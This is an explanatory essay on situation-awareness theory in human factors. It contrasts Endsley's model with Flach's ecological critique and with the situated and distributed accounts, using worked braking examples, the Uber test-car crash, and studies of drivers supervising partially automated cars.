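The operator's distraction can't explain why a car that had detected something 5.6 seconds earlier was still travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. Uber had turned off Volvo's built-in forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of people supervising each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

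An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg and, if Uber is right, its later software would have too. A failure is usually counted as a cause if the accident wouldn't have happened without it, and by that test the operator's inattention and the software's shortcomings were both causes. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and safety culture as contributing factors. The same facts would allow a different ranking. Uber's failings matter more for preventing another death, because a new operator sitting alone in the same car would have had the same reasons to stop watching.

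In 2019 prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

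## What does Flach mean by saying that context matters?

Besides worrying about circular reasoning, Flach thinks that SA researchers have concentrated on awareness and neglected the situation. The stopped truck illustrates this.

Suppose the motorway scene could happen on either a dry day or a wet one. In both cases, the car is travelling at 30 metres per second when the van moves aside and reveals the truck 90 metres ahead, so the driver sees the same objects at the same distances. But the driver has about a second to start braking on the dry road, and may have to brake immediately on the wet one.

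### When is it too late to brake?

A car travelling at speed *v* needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d* to stop within a distance *d*. Here that is 30²/(2 × 90), or 5 metres per second squared (m/s²). If the dry road allows 8 m/s², the car can stop in 56 metres, which leaves 34 metres to spare, or 1.1 seconds at its current speed. If the wet road allows only 5 m/s², the car needs all 90 metres.

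When braking is the driver's only option, the last point at which it still works is an action boundary, the limit beyond which no available action avoids the bad outcome. The boundary also depends on the traffic, because if the next lane is empty, the driver may still be able to steer round the truck after it is too late to stop.

| Speed | Distance to the truck | Hardest braking the road allows | Distance needed to stop | Time left to start braking |
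| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 8 m/s² (dry) | 56 m | 1.1 s |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 5 m/s² (wet) | 90 m | none |
| 25 m/s | 90 m | 5 m/s² (wet) | 63 m | 1.1 s |
| 30 m/s | 120 m | 5 m/s² (wet) | 90 m | 1.0 s |

A driver who brakes as hard as possible one second after the van moves will stop about four metres short of the truck on the dry road but will crash at 62 kilometres an hour on the wet road. The last two rows show how the driver could have made up for the lost second, either by slowing down in the rain or by being able to see farther ahead.

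On either road, a driver could correctly answer all three SAGAT questions suggested earlier for this scene, even though on the wet road it is too late to stop by the time of the freeze. Endsley can easily add a question about grip, since she counts knowing that this road is wet as SA. But a researcher first has to realise that grip matters, by studying the road and the car.

### The ant and the beach

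In *Maintaining Situation Awareness when Stalking Cognition in the Wild*, a chapter in the 1995 conference proceedings, Flach explains why context matters with a parable from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. An ant crossing a beach follows a winding path. Someone who saw only a drawing of the path might credit the ant with an elaborate plan, when the ant was mostly going round ridges and pebbles. Flach concludes that theories must include "both the reality of the ant and the reality of the beach".

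Simon drew a different lesson from the ant. If most of the complexity of its path comes from the beach, the ant may be quite simple, and so may a person. He went on to study human thinking as a fairly simple information-processing system, and this is the tradition Flach wants to move beyond. The parable supports Flach's claim that behaviour can't be explained without the environment, but it doesn't show that person and environment have to be studied as one system.

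Flach's example of a theory that does combine them comes from a 1938 paper on driving by Laurence Crooks and James Gibson, who later founded the ecological approach. They described a "field of safe travel", a tongue-shaped area of road ahead containing the paths that the car can take without hitting anything. Parked cars and kerbs push its edges inwards. A smaller zone inside the field covers the distance the car needs to stop, and a careful driver keeps the field longer than that zone.

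When the van moves aside, the truck cuts the field to 90 metres. The stopping zone is 56 metres long on the dry road and 90 on the wet one. Its length depends on the tyres and the speed as well as the road. A driver can misjudge both lengths and crash, so they are not just impressions in the driver's mind. Flach wants SA research to study relations of this kind between a person, a machine and the world.

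### Two theories of signs

In 2015 Flach returned to the subject in a commentary on Endsley subtitled "Context Matters!". This time he traced the dispute to two theories of signs.

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure described a sign as having two parts. In the example Flach uses in his online essay *Psychology as a science of what matters*, these are the letters C-A-T and the idea of a kind of house pet. The link between them is arbitrary, and other languages use different letters for the same idea. A researcher who studies signs in this way needs to know how people interpret them, but doesn't need to know much about cats.

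The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce added a third part, the thing in the world that the sign is about. Flach emphasises what happens when somebody acts on the interpretation. For the driver, the sign is the growing image of the truck, and the interpretation is the belief that the truck has stopped and there is time to brake. The third part includes the truck, the car's speed and the grip of the road, which determine whether the driver can safely act on that belief. On the wet road, the same sign could lead the driver to the same belief, but it would be wrong.

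Flach argues that studying the three parts in pairs cannot show what they do together. He borrows a contrast from the psychologist William Mace. Researchers with the two-part view ask "How do we see the world the way we do?", while those with the three-part view ask how we see it "the way it is". Flach thinks the second question is more useful to designers, because designing a display that improves piloting requires some understanding of how aircraft fly.

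Flach blames the two-part view in psychology on linguistics and on the comparison of the mind to a computer. Researchers came to treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols and to judge it by the standards of logic. In human factors, they described the user in one vocabulary and the environment in another, as if the environment were a container with a person inside it. SA was then easy to add to the existing diagrams as "yet another box in the processing stream". In Flach's view, this treats mind and matter as two systems, whereas the three-part view treats them as one.

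This is unfair to Endsley in one respect. A strict follower of Saussure has no way to call an interpretation false, but SAGAT compares a driver's answers with what was actually on the road, so her theory includes the world. Flach's complaint is stronger if it is about the role she gives the world, because SAGAT uses it mainly to check answers. The score shows whether the driver's beliefs were true, but not whether they were the beliefs needed to stop the car.

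### How much of the meaning is in the road?

Flach puts his view more boldly in *Symbols, Signs, and Signals*, another online essay, where he writes that "Meaning is NOT a product of mind!" He uses the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between symbols, signs and signals. A flag is a symbol, which people can interpret in different ways. Red for danger is a sign, whose meaning depends on a social convention. The pattern of light that reaches a driver's eye is a signal, whose meaning nobody had to invent.

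Braking provides a good example of a signal. A truck 2.5 metres wide and 90 metres away takes up about 1.6 degrees of the driver's view. If the car is approaching it at 30 metres per second, the truck's image grows by about 0.53 degrees per second. The image's size divided by its rate of growth, a ratio researchers call tau, is three seconds, which is the time until the car reaches the truck. A truck twice as wide would have an image twice as large that grew twice as fast, so the ratio would be the same. The driver can in principle see how much time is left without knowing the truck's width, its distance or the car's speed.

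But tau is three seconds on both roads. The truck's image contains no information about grip, so the driver can't use it alone to locate the action boundary. Drivers have to rely on other sources, such as the shine on the road, the feel of the brakes, or their memory of driving in the rain. A person who has been supervising the automation for an hour hasn't felt the brakes in that time. So even in the case that best illustrates the importance of context, the driver needs something like the stored knowledge that Endsley calls a mental model.

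Flach can accept this. He thinks the argument over whether people construct meaning or pick it up from the world has held the field back, and he wants room for both. His slogan is much stronger than the position he ends up defending. (When a reader complained that the essay was "needlessly complex", he agreed that the criticism was fair and said he had written it for other academics.)

### Studying limits instead of causes

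In the conference chapter, Flach borrows a history of physics from Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld. Physicists once explained heat by a substance called caloric, which supposedly flowed from hot things to cold ones. Mechanical theories came next, in which separate particles push and pull each other, and later field theories, in which the whole arrangement determines what each part does. Flach compares SA, when people use it as a cause, to caloric. His example of a mechanical theory is the information-processing model, which he calls the right programme for its time, and he now wants a field theory to follow it.

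Flach's example of a field explanation is a population of foxes and rabbits. The number of foxes and the number of rabbits depend on each other, so he thinks it is a mistake to ask which one determines the other. Likewise, a driver's braking changes what the driver sees, which changes the braking.

Flach proposes that researchers study two kinds of constraint, an idea he developed with Cindy Dominguez. Constraints on action limit what a person and machine can do, and constraints on information limit what they can find out. In *What Matters?*, Flach and Voorhorst (2016) call the corresponding relations "affording" and "specifying", and add a third, "satisfying", which concerns whether the result meets the person's goals.

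In the motorway scene, the speed, brakes and grip limit action, and the van limits information by hiding the truck. The two kinds of limit affect each other. With a clear view of the truck from 120 metres, the driver would have a second to spare even in the rain.

The automation has limits too. Suppose the cruise control can't brake harder than 3 m/s². It would need 150 metres to stop, so at 90 metres it can't avoid the truck even if it detects it immediately. On the dry road, a person still can if they start braking within 1.1 seconds. The Uber test car had this kind of limit on its braking. Anyone supervising such a system needs to know the limits of what it can handle, preferably before it reaches them.

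This is a useful way to analyse a job, and it doesn't depend on the history of physics. The formula for the action boundary is Newtonian mechanics, the kind of theory Flach ranks below field theories. The comparison with physics also can't show that psychology should develop in the same order as physics did.

A bigger problem with giving up causes is that two people can face the same limits and act differently. Suppose two drivers meet the truck on the dry road with the same speed, grip and view, but only one brakes in time. Those limits can't explain the difference. Perhaps the other driver was reading a message. Flach could count that as a limit on information too, but then he would be explaining the crash by what one driver knew and the other didn't, much as Endsley would.

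### Endsley's seven fallacies

Flach's commentary appeared in the same journal issue as Endsley's *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, to which he was responding. In that article she answers two decades of criticism, and attributes seven fallacies to her critics:

1. The three levels of SA are linear.
2. The model describes data-driven information processing.
3. The model deals with SA as a product and neglects the process of acquiring it.
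4. The model isn't cyclical or dynamic.
5. The model leaves out meaning.
6. SA is all contained in working memory.
7. The model takes a "Cartesian" view, with awareness in the head and the situation outside it.

Endsley replies to the criticism that her model is linear by saying that its levels are ascending levels of awareness, not stages that people go through in order, since projection can guide perception. Others who use the model have accepted this. For example, *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023), which extends the model to teams of people and AI, describes the higher levels as directing the lower ones.

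Stanton and colleagues nevertheless find "a certain linear or sequential flavour" in definitions of SA. The passage they quote from Endsley is strange evidence for linearity, because it describes people operating "in a closed-loop manner". They actually object to the fixed order of input, processing, output and feedback. They also describe her levels as a series in which a person interprets Level 1 data to reach Level 2 SA, then uses both to reach Level 3.

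Endsley's own wording encourages readers to treat the levels as a sequence. By her definition, people perceive elements, comprehend "their" meaning and project "their" status, so the later steps seem to need the earlier ones. The 1996 classification of pilots' errors also works most naturally if a failure of perception comes before a failure of comprehension. Endsley is right about the model as a whole, but the misreading is understandable.

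Endsley is clearly right that her model isn't purely data-driven. Her 1995 paper describes people alternating between goal-driven and data-driven processing, and Stanton and colleagues themselves list goals, experience, expectations and interface design among the influences on what people perceive. Stanton and colleagues are also right that the model descends from the input-processing-output models of earlier cognitive psychology, but that origin isn't necessarily a fault.

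The charge about product and process is also mostly wrong, because the model covers situation assessment too. Flach complains instead that researchers waste energy separating the two, and jokes that such debates are "symptomatic of low SA". He undervalues the distinction, which is useful for comparing displays.

Endsley answers the claim that the model isn't dynamic by pointing out its feedback loop from action to perception. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the model is static, but it doesn't fully answer Flach, because the loop contains only a general "state of the environment". The loop doesn't represent how a car slows down, or why it slows down less well in the rain.

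Endsley says her model does deal with meaning, because Level 2 SA is an understanding of what things mean for a person's goals. But she and Flach use the word differently. In her sense, the truck has no meaning for a driver who hasn't noticed it, while in Flach's sense its meaning includes the extra danger created by the wet road, whatever the driver thinks. Designers need both ideas, because a warning is meant to tell drivers about a danger they haven't yet understood.

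Endsley's reply about working memory is probably her strongest. The 1995 model gives a large role to schemata and mental models, which are in long-term memory, and her 2021 review found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory. Flach's argument about context doesn't depend on this point.

The term "Cartesian" refers to the philosopher René Descartes, who treated mind and matter as separate substances. Endsley replies that her model isn't strictly in the head, because it includes the environment, the interface and the automation as influences on SA. But SA itself remains a state of a person's knowledge, separate from the world it describes. Flach objects to that separation, so on this point Endsley has rejected the label "Cartesian" more than the position. Her position isn't obviously mistaken, though, because people have false beliefs about the road, and it is hard to describe a false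 belief without distinguishing it from the road.

In another 2015 commentary, Wickens agreed with Endsley that these are fallacies and strongly endorsed SA as a useful concept. He also singled out the distinction between SA and choice and the difficulty of Level 3 SA for further discussion.

Most of Endsley's replies show that her model has a place for something critics said was missing. That answers their objection, but it doesn't tell a researcher what to put in that place for a particular job. Flach thinks the field has neglected this part of the work.

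### Where the two accounts lead to different advice

Much of what Flach wants would fit into Endsley's framework. Knowing that there is one second left to brake could count as Level 3 SA, and the braking formula gives the correct answer. A researcher could use Flach's analysis to decide what drivers need to know, and then use SAGAT to test whether they know it.

Endsley and Flach would begin the work differently, however. Endsley's goal-directed task analysis starts with interviews. Few drivers have braked as hard as possible on a wet motorway, so they may not mention the boundary, or may put it in the wrong place. Someone who starts with the car and the road can calculate it without asking anyone. But the calculation wouldn't show that drivers tend to forget which mode the cruise control is in, and interviews might.

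Their remedies can also differ. A designer who starts with SA will tend to ask how to make the driver better informed. Flach describes constraints as "the objects of design", which suggests changing the situation too. If the automation slowed the car to 25 metres per second whenever the road was wet, the driver would regain the lost 1.1 seconds without knowing anything new. Endsley's theory doesn't rule this out, but it wouldn't raise anyone's SAGAT score, so a team that judged its designs by SAGAT could easily overlook it. *Supporting Productive Thinking* (Flach, 2017) connects the three-part view of signs to Rasmussen's work, including ecological interface design, a method of making such constraints visible on displays.

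It is harder to find an experiment in which Endsley and Flach would predict different results. Suppose one display lists the truck's distance, the car's speed and the road's grip, while another marks the place where the car would stop under full braking. Flach would expect the second to work better because it shows how the situation limits what the driver can do. Endsley would probably expect the same, because the driver wouldn't have to work out what the numbers mean.

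A more revealing test would be to look for drivers who begin braking earlier in the wet but can't say, when the simulation freezes, how slippery the road is or how much time they have. On Flach's account, these drivers are well adapted to the situation. They would score low on SAGAT, although Endsley could explain their success as automatic behaviour. If there were many such drivers, SAGAT would fail to measure much of what keeps people safe. There would be less reason to want a different kind of theory if drivers who braked at the right time could nearly always answer the questions too.

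### What would Flach measure?

Flach doesn't offer a measure to replace SAGAT. One can build part of one from his account by dividing the braking the driver needs by the braking the road allows. When the van moves aside, this ratio is 5/8 on the dry road and 1 on the wet one. If it is above 1, the driver can no longer stop in time. But the ratio would be the same if the driver were asleep, so it measures how dangerous the situation is and not how aware the driver is of it.

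To measure how well drivers fit their situation, a researcher would have to change the boundary and see whether their behaviour changes too. For example, the same people could drive on dry and wet roads in a simulator. Those sensitive to the boundary would slow down, leave longer gaps or brake earlier in the wet. This is practical for braking because a short formula gives the right answer. No such formula exists for a ship's officer in a crowded strait or a controller with a dozen aircraft on the screen.

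Flach does offer advice on how to measure. He argues that every measurement disturbs what it measures, including measurements of behaviour, so researchers should use several different methods and see whether the results agree. He also thinks laboratory tasks can make the problem worse. Rasmussen and Klein tried hard to bias experts towards the behaviour they expected, but had little success when the experts were doing their own kind of work. People in an unfamiliar laboratory have less to guide them besides what the experimenter seems to want, so Flach warns that experimenters there "may be seeing little more than their own reflections".

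Flach's point about context is a reason to give more weight to the results from nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator than to those from students eliminating coloured boxes. But it doesn't determine how realistic a study has to be. Even the best driving simulator leaves out the fear of being hurt, and a test on a real motorway can't include a real collision.

Flach criticises researchers who divide thinking into ever smaller pieces without a "stopping rule" for deciding when they have gone too far. He needs a similar rule for adding context. The road's grip affects when the driver must brake, but so do the tyres, the people who maintain them, and the company that decided how hard the automation may brake. His general answer is to include whatever limits action or information, which would include all of these.

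## Does awareness belong to a person or to the whole system?

In Endsley's theory, SA is one person's knowledge. Three rival accounts each describe something larger: a person acting in an environment, a person together with the displays they consult, or all the people and devices that do a job.

Landing an airliner shows why a researcher might attribute awareness to the whole system. Stanton and colleagues take the example from Edwin Hutchins, who studied how cockpit crews share mental work. During the descent, the crew slows the aircraft in steps from 245 knots to 128 and changes the shape of the wings at each step. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the pilots look them up beforehand and mark them on the airspeed dial with small sliding pointers, called speed bugs, so that they don't have to remember them. If a SAGAT freeze blanked the displays, the pilots would probably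 fail a question about the speeds even though they were landing the aircraft well.

Endsley could reply that the researcher should instead ask whether the aircraft is too fast for its present wing setting. That is a better question, but the pilots answer it by comparing a needle with a pointer, and the freeze hides both.

### Expecting, looking and revising

Kip Smith and Peter Hancock set out the first alternative in the conference volume edited by Gilson and colleagues. They start from the perceptual cycle, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser described in 1976. In this cycle, people's knowledge directs where they look and what they do, and what they find changes that knowledge, which then directs their next look. A driver who wonders why the van is moving over looks past it, sees the truck, and then checks the mirror for a way round.

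Endsley's model also has a feedback loop, but she uses "SA" for the knowledge a person has at a given moment. Smith and Hancock use it for the capacity that keeps the cycle going and fits it to the task, and they deny that SA is a snapshot of a mental model. They point out that experienced air traffic controllers often notice that they are "losing the picture" as it happens. They argue that SA must therefore be more than the picture, because it also lets controllers judge that the picture is no longer good enough. This argument isn't decisive, because Endsley counts a person's confidence in what they know as part of SA.

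Smith and Hancock study the person and the environment together, as Flach does, but add that goals and standards must come from the task, not from the person. Otherwise, whatever a controller happened to notice would count as perfect SA. For air traffic control they sketch a "risk space", a graph with the distance between two aircraft on one axis and their relative speed on the other. In one region of the graph the aircraft can carry on, in another the controller should intervene, and in a third the pilots must take evasive action. As the aircraft fly, they trace a path across the graph that shows which region they are heading toward. The graph is a researcher's description of what a competent controller responds to, and Smith and Hancock don't claim that controllers have it in their heads.

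They also say that a person has SA only while actively seeking information and taking action towards the task's goals, so someone who merely watches doesn't have it. Applied strictly, this condition would exclude many people who supervise automation, including a driver who sits watching the road and sees the truck. That seems too strict, though it fits the finding that people who only watch tend to understand less.

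A wrong expectation can misdirect the cycle. Stanton and colleagues suggest that noise, buffeting and instrument readings led the pilot flying Air France 447 to believe that the aircraft was going too fast. He put it into a climb, which would slow it down, and it stalled. They offer this only as one plausible explanation, and it is hard to check because the pilot died.

### Knowing where to look

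Chiappe, Strybel and Vu (2015), in *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations*, distinguish two kinds of SA. In one, operators store the information themselves. In the other, they leave it in the world but remember where it is and can get it quickly. The pilots have the second kind of SA about their landing speeds. Chiappe and his colleagues call this situated SA and object that Endsley's model counts only the first kind.

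People usually don't need to remember everything around them, and doing so would be hard work. According to CHAAT's *A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)*, a summary by the research group that developed the idea, they keep only a general outline of which objects are around them and where. The group presents this as an addition to Endsley's model. The unit of study is a person and the displays within reach, but part of the awareness is still in the person's head, because the person has to know where to look.

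Chiappe and colleagues favour SPAM, in which operators answer questions with the displays on. This suits their theory because operators get credit for knowing where to look. But nobody asks drivers these questions on the road, and a driver who knows where to find a warning symbol might still go an hour without looking at it.

### Spreading awareness over people and devices

Distributed SA goes furthest. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, define it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", where the system includes devices as well as people. They illustrate it with a fire crew:

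1. A handheld gas analyser measures the gas in a building, compares it with a threshold, and shows that the level could be hazardous.
2. A firefighter reads the display, decides that the level is dangerous, and prepares to leave.
3. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk, and orders everyone back to the vehicles.

The commander never sees the reading and nobody explains it, but the firefighter's pause is enough if the commander knows the crew's habits. Stanton and his colleagues suggest that Endsley's three levels might be divided among the analyser, the firefighter and the commander, with the analyser perceiving, the firefighter comprehending and the commander projecting.

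Earlier theories of team SA held that team members need the same understanding of the parts of the situation that concern them all. Stanton and colleagues think this can direct attention to the wrong things. The firefighter needs to know the way out, while the commander needs to know where the whole crew is, and sharing everything might confuse them both. Their knowledge has to be compatible, so that each can do their part. One member can also make up for what another has missed, as when the commander warns a firefighter who hasn't seen a reading.

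In a later review, Stanton and colleagues call each exchange between people or devices a transaction. Two pilots who hear the same instruction from air traffic control use it differently, because one is flying and the other is monitoring. A researcher who studied only one of the pilots would miss how the two uses fit together.

### How researchers map it

To map distributed SA, a researcher must find out what knowledge a job uses and how the pieces connect. Stanton and colleagues did this for the operations room of a Type 23 frigate, using a land-based simulator at HMS Dryad, a Royal Navy training school. An observer sat behind an officer, plugged into the officer's console, and recorded radio messages, conversations, gestures and notes during simulated threats from aircraft, ships and submarines.

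The researchers also interviewed an expert about the decisions involved, then reduced the answers to "knowledge objects". For example, the expert said the plan depended on the nature of the threat, the available intelligence and the climatic conditions, which became the objects "threat", "intelligence" and "weather". They joined the objects with labelled links such as "has", "is" or "causes", and marked which objects each phase of the work used.

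The finished network had 64 objects. The researchers treated the 12 objects with at least five links each as the core, which included threat, range, radar, weapons and the enemy's intent. Identifying targets used five of these core objects, while engaging targets used ten. Stanton and his colleagues speculated that workload and uncertainty rise with the number of active objects, but they hadn't tested this.

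The map is useful for planning who has to tell what to whom, but it has a serious gap as a measure of awareness. Stanton and his colleagues describe the network as the "ideal" collection of knowledge for a mission and say it is probably best to build it afterwards. It therefore shows what knowledge the ship's company and its equipment needed between them, but not whether anyone had it at the time. The researchers suggest colouring each object to show who was using it, which would help if they could establish who was. The choice of core objects also depends on how an analyst words the links, much as the questions in SAGAT depend on who does the task analysis.

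There is little evidence that distributed SA is related to how well teams perform. The frigate study didn't compare good crews with bad ones, and it left the question of how changing the network affects errors and speed to later research. The review by Stanton and colleagues refers to growing laboratory evidence that applying SA principles improves performance, citing a 2013 study by Sorensen and Stanton. But it gives no figures, and its stated purpose was to assess theories without examining the experiments in detail. Tests of individual SA correlate only modestly with performance, but hundreds of published results support that estimate.

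### A memory test with two readings

If people remember less when they have more help from colleagues and tools, they may have sensibly left the remembering to them, or they may have understood less. An experiment on military planning shows how hard it is to tell which.

Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2009), in *How can we support the commander's involvement in the planning process?*, studied whether a commander who has left the room can still take part in planning. They gave 36 teams of three a planning task based on chess. The teams planned both face to face and at a distance, using various communication technologies. Planning time and overall workload hardly changed, but when the teams were apart, they made many more chess moves, were under more time pressure, and did much better on a surprise memory test.

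A supporter of distributed SA could say that people in the same room had less need to remember because they could check with one another. Their lower scores would then reflect a different division of labour, and the similar planning times would suggest that it did no harm. Endsley could say that the people in the room had poorer SA, and that a team can take the same time to make a plan whether or not everyone understands it. The separated teams also made more moves, so they may have remembered more just because they had handled the pieces more.

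The memory test can't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could let half the participants look things up and time their answers. If the face-to-face teams then answered as quickly and accurately as the others, they probably just hadn't memorized details they knew where to find. The researcher could also change the situation without warning and see which teams noticed that their plan no longer worked.

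Leaving information with a device works only if people can get it back in a usable form. Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2010), in *From the 6 Ps of planning to the 4 Ds of digitization*, analysed more than 3,000 communications in a live exercise at army headquarters with a new digital command system. The system may have held a great deal of information, but it had a poor interface and staff had trouble using that information. People who bypassed the system and talked by radio did more with the same kind of data.

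### Can a display be aware of anything?

In her 2015 reply to critics, Endsley reviews situated and distributed SA and objects that a display or a report holds data but isn't aware of anything. In her view, Salmon, Stanton and their colleagues confuse the sources of SA with SA itself. She argues that a device could have SA only if it were conscious of the situation and made decisions independently. She also warns that if SA belongs to the system, designers may think it is enough for the necessary information to be somewhere in the system, even if it never reaches the person who has to act.

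Roel van Winsen and Sidney Dekker answered that this misunderstands the claim, which is that awareness emerges from people and tools working together, not that each part of the system is aware. They add that using tools to extend our thinking is part of what makes us human. Like other critics, they accuse Endsley of separating the mind from the world. They also find her definition circular, because it excludes by stipulation any information that the decision maker isn't aware of. They ask whether something is information before somebody treats it as information, and conclude that if it isn't, a person's SA has nothing to be accurate about.

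The last step doesn't follow. Poisonous gas is in the building whether or not anybody reads the analyser, so a firefighter who thinks the air is safe is wrong. Van Winsen and Dekker are more persuasive about emergence, since a crew can do things with a gas analyser that none of its members could do alone. But that shows only that the crew and the analyser work as a system. Whether to call that "awareness" is largely a choice of words. Stanton and colleagues come close to conceding Endsley's point when they write that devices have SA at least as "holders of contextually relevant information".

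Endsley's warning applies to a careless version of distributed SA. Stanton and colleagues require the right information to reach the right person or device at the right time, so they too would count it as a failure if information appeared on a display but never reached the person who needed it. Endsley's condition for devices is also harder to apply to modern automation than to a gas analyser. A car that detects a truck and decides to brake makes its own decision, but it need not be conscious of the truck.

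Supporters of distributed SA now make weaker claims for it. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2010), in *Is situation awareness all in the mind?*, concluded that distributed SA gave the most comprehensive explanation of how people and technology work together. In the later review, several of the same researchers conclude that no theory is best for every problem, and that models of individual SA suit stable, scripted tasks such as a pilot's checklist.

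### A fault that nobody reads

Suppose dirt blocks the camera that a partially automated car uses to detect vehicles ahead. A small amber symbol appears on the dashboard, but the driver doesn't read it. Twenty minutes later, a van ahead moves aside, revealing a truck, and the car doesn't brake.

| View | What it studies | What went wrong | What it would change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endsley's model | The driver's knowledge | The driver didn't perceive the symbol (Level 1 SA) and so wrongly believed that the car would brake | Make the symbol easier to notice and understand |
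| Perceptual cycle | The driver acting on the road | The driver expected the camera to work, so didn't check, and nothing corrected the expectation | Teach drivers to expect such faults and give them a reason to check |
| Situated SA | The driver and the dashboard | The driver may have known where to look but had no prompt to do so | Keep the symbol in a fixed place and add a cue to look there |
| Distributed SA | The driver, the car and the links between them | The warning never passed from the car to the driver, and the car drove on as if it had | Require a response from the driver, and slow the car down if none comes |

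These remedies overlap, and a sensible designer might adopt all of them. The distributed view is the most likely to lead to the last one, because it counts the car's behaviour after the warning as part of the same failure. HindSight (2021), a magazine on air traffic safety, similarly argues that in recent accidents, automation that wasn't broken failed to pass on critical information because its designers hadn't fully considered what people would need from it.

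The measures differ more sharply than the remedies do. If a researcher used SPAM and asked whether the camera was working, the driver could glance at the symbol and answer correctly within a second. The driver would score well despite having had no idea, until the question came, that anything was wrong. In a SAGAT freeze, the same driver would probably say that the camera was fine, and the researcher would learn that the driver hadn't noticed the fault.

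A map of distributed SA could also miss this failure. The network would show "camera fault" linked to the driver's task of watching the road, even if the driver had not read the symbol. To detect the failure, the analyst would have to find out what one person, the driver, knew.

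## What happens to people who supervise automated cars?

People supervise automated cars in three different ways. With partial automation, they sit behind the wheel and watch the road while the car steers. With conditional automation, they may read or answer email until the car signals them to drive. Other people help driverless taxis from an office, sometimes on another continent, and see the street only on a screen.

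### Watching a partially automated car

De Winter, Happee and colleagues found in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (2014) that drivers in early studies reported supervising a car to be easier than driving one. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their workload at 43.5 on average when driving by hand and 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance. When the car also steered, the average was 22.7. Drivers also had more attention to spare. Given tasks on a screen in the car, they completed 12% more with cruise control than by hand, and more than two and a half times as many when the car also steered.

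Automating the steering makes the big difference, because a person who steers has to look at the road and correct the wheel at least every three seconds or so. The effect on awareness depended on how drivers used the attention this freed. Those who had a reason to look out for objects noticed more with automation than without it, while those who took up another task noticed less.

De Winter and colleagues cite Flach's 1995 paper to argue that workload and SA need well-defined measures because they are constructs, not causal agents. But one measure of SA they accept is how a driver responds to a critical event, which risks the circularity Flach warned about.

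In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled 41 studies, all of cars that need constant supervision. The studies had 1,482 participants in total, and 19 of the studies took place on real roads.

| Partial automation compared with driving by hand | Independent samples | Difference, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
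| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental workload | 26 | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 17 | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Doing side tasks | 10 | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |

Workload hardly differed between manual and automated driving. This finding differs less from the 2014 review than it appears to, because that review based its workload average on self-ratings, drew mostly on simulator studies and included cars that needed less supervision. In the newer data, people still tended to rate manual driving as harder, but the difference was clear only in studies that gave them a side task in both modes. Reaction-time tests suggested that workload was slightly higher with automation. That result is hard to interpret because drivers may react slowly when they are overloaded or when they are half asleep.

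The result for side tasks is also shaky. It came mainly from three simulator samples, and the seven samples from real roads showed no significant difference. Vasta and Biondi found signs that journals had favoured significant results on workload and side tasks, but no such signs for gaze, so the finding that drivers look away more is the most solid of the three. Experience may also matter, since drivers already used to partial automation gave more attention to side tasks when it was on in two of the studies.

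Vasta and Biondi suggest that people look elsewhere to relieve boredom, much as they pick up a phone at a red light. Vasta and Biondi cite NHTSA's guideline that a single glance away from the road should last no more than two seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 60 metres in that time. A driver who glanced down just as the van moved aside would look up 30 metres from the stopped truck, too close to stop even on a dry road.

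### Looking at the hazard and still crashing

Making drivers look at the road solves only part of the problem. Trent Victor and his colleagues tried it in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation in three experiments on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid.

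Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the car or the bag while looking at it. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a presentation from Volvo Cars, compares these 21 drivers' ratings of their trust in the automation with those of the 55 who didn't crash. A further analysis, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021), found that requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't make them respond sooner. Drivers with high trust tended to respond later, or not at all.

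The 21 drivers were looking at the object, so an eye-tracker would have recorded them as attentive. They had at least some Level 1 SA, but they apparently didn't grasp in time that they would have to act. Victor and his colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, and it closely resembles Endsley's account of a default assumption. Although the drivers had been told about the car's limits, they had just seen it deal with everything for half an hour, and they expected it to deal with the object too.

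However, the researchers inferred the mistaken expectation partly from the crash. The eye camera showed that these drivers were looking, but there are other possible explanations. A driver might have understood the danger and waited a moment to see whether the car would brake. Even a short wait could cause a crash, since there is only 1.1 seconds to spare on the dry road in the truck example. Another driver might have understood the situation and decided that a garbage bag wasn't worth swerving for. A SAGAT question about what drivers expected the car to do would help separate these possibilities.

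A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it. Across three events in which a hazard developed, drivers using partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than those driving by hand, and came closer to a collision. Most of those driving by hand acted before the hazard had fully developed. The time drivers took to first look at a hazard differed significantly between manual and partly automated driving in only one event, in which a pedestrian ultimately didn't step out, and the researchers suspect that the difference arose by chance.

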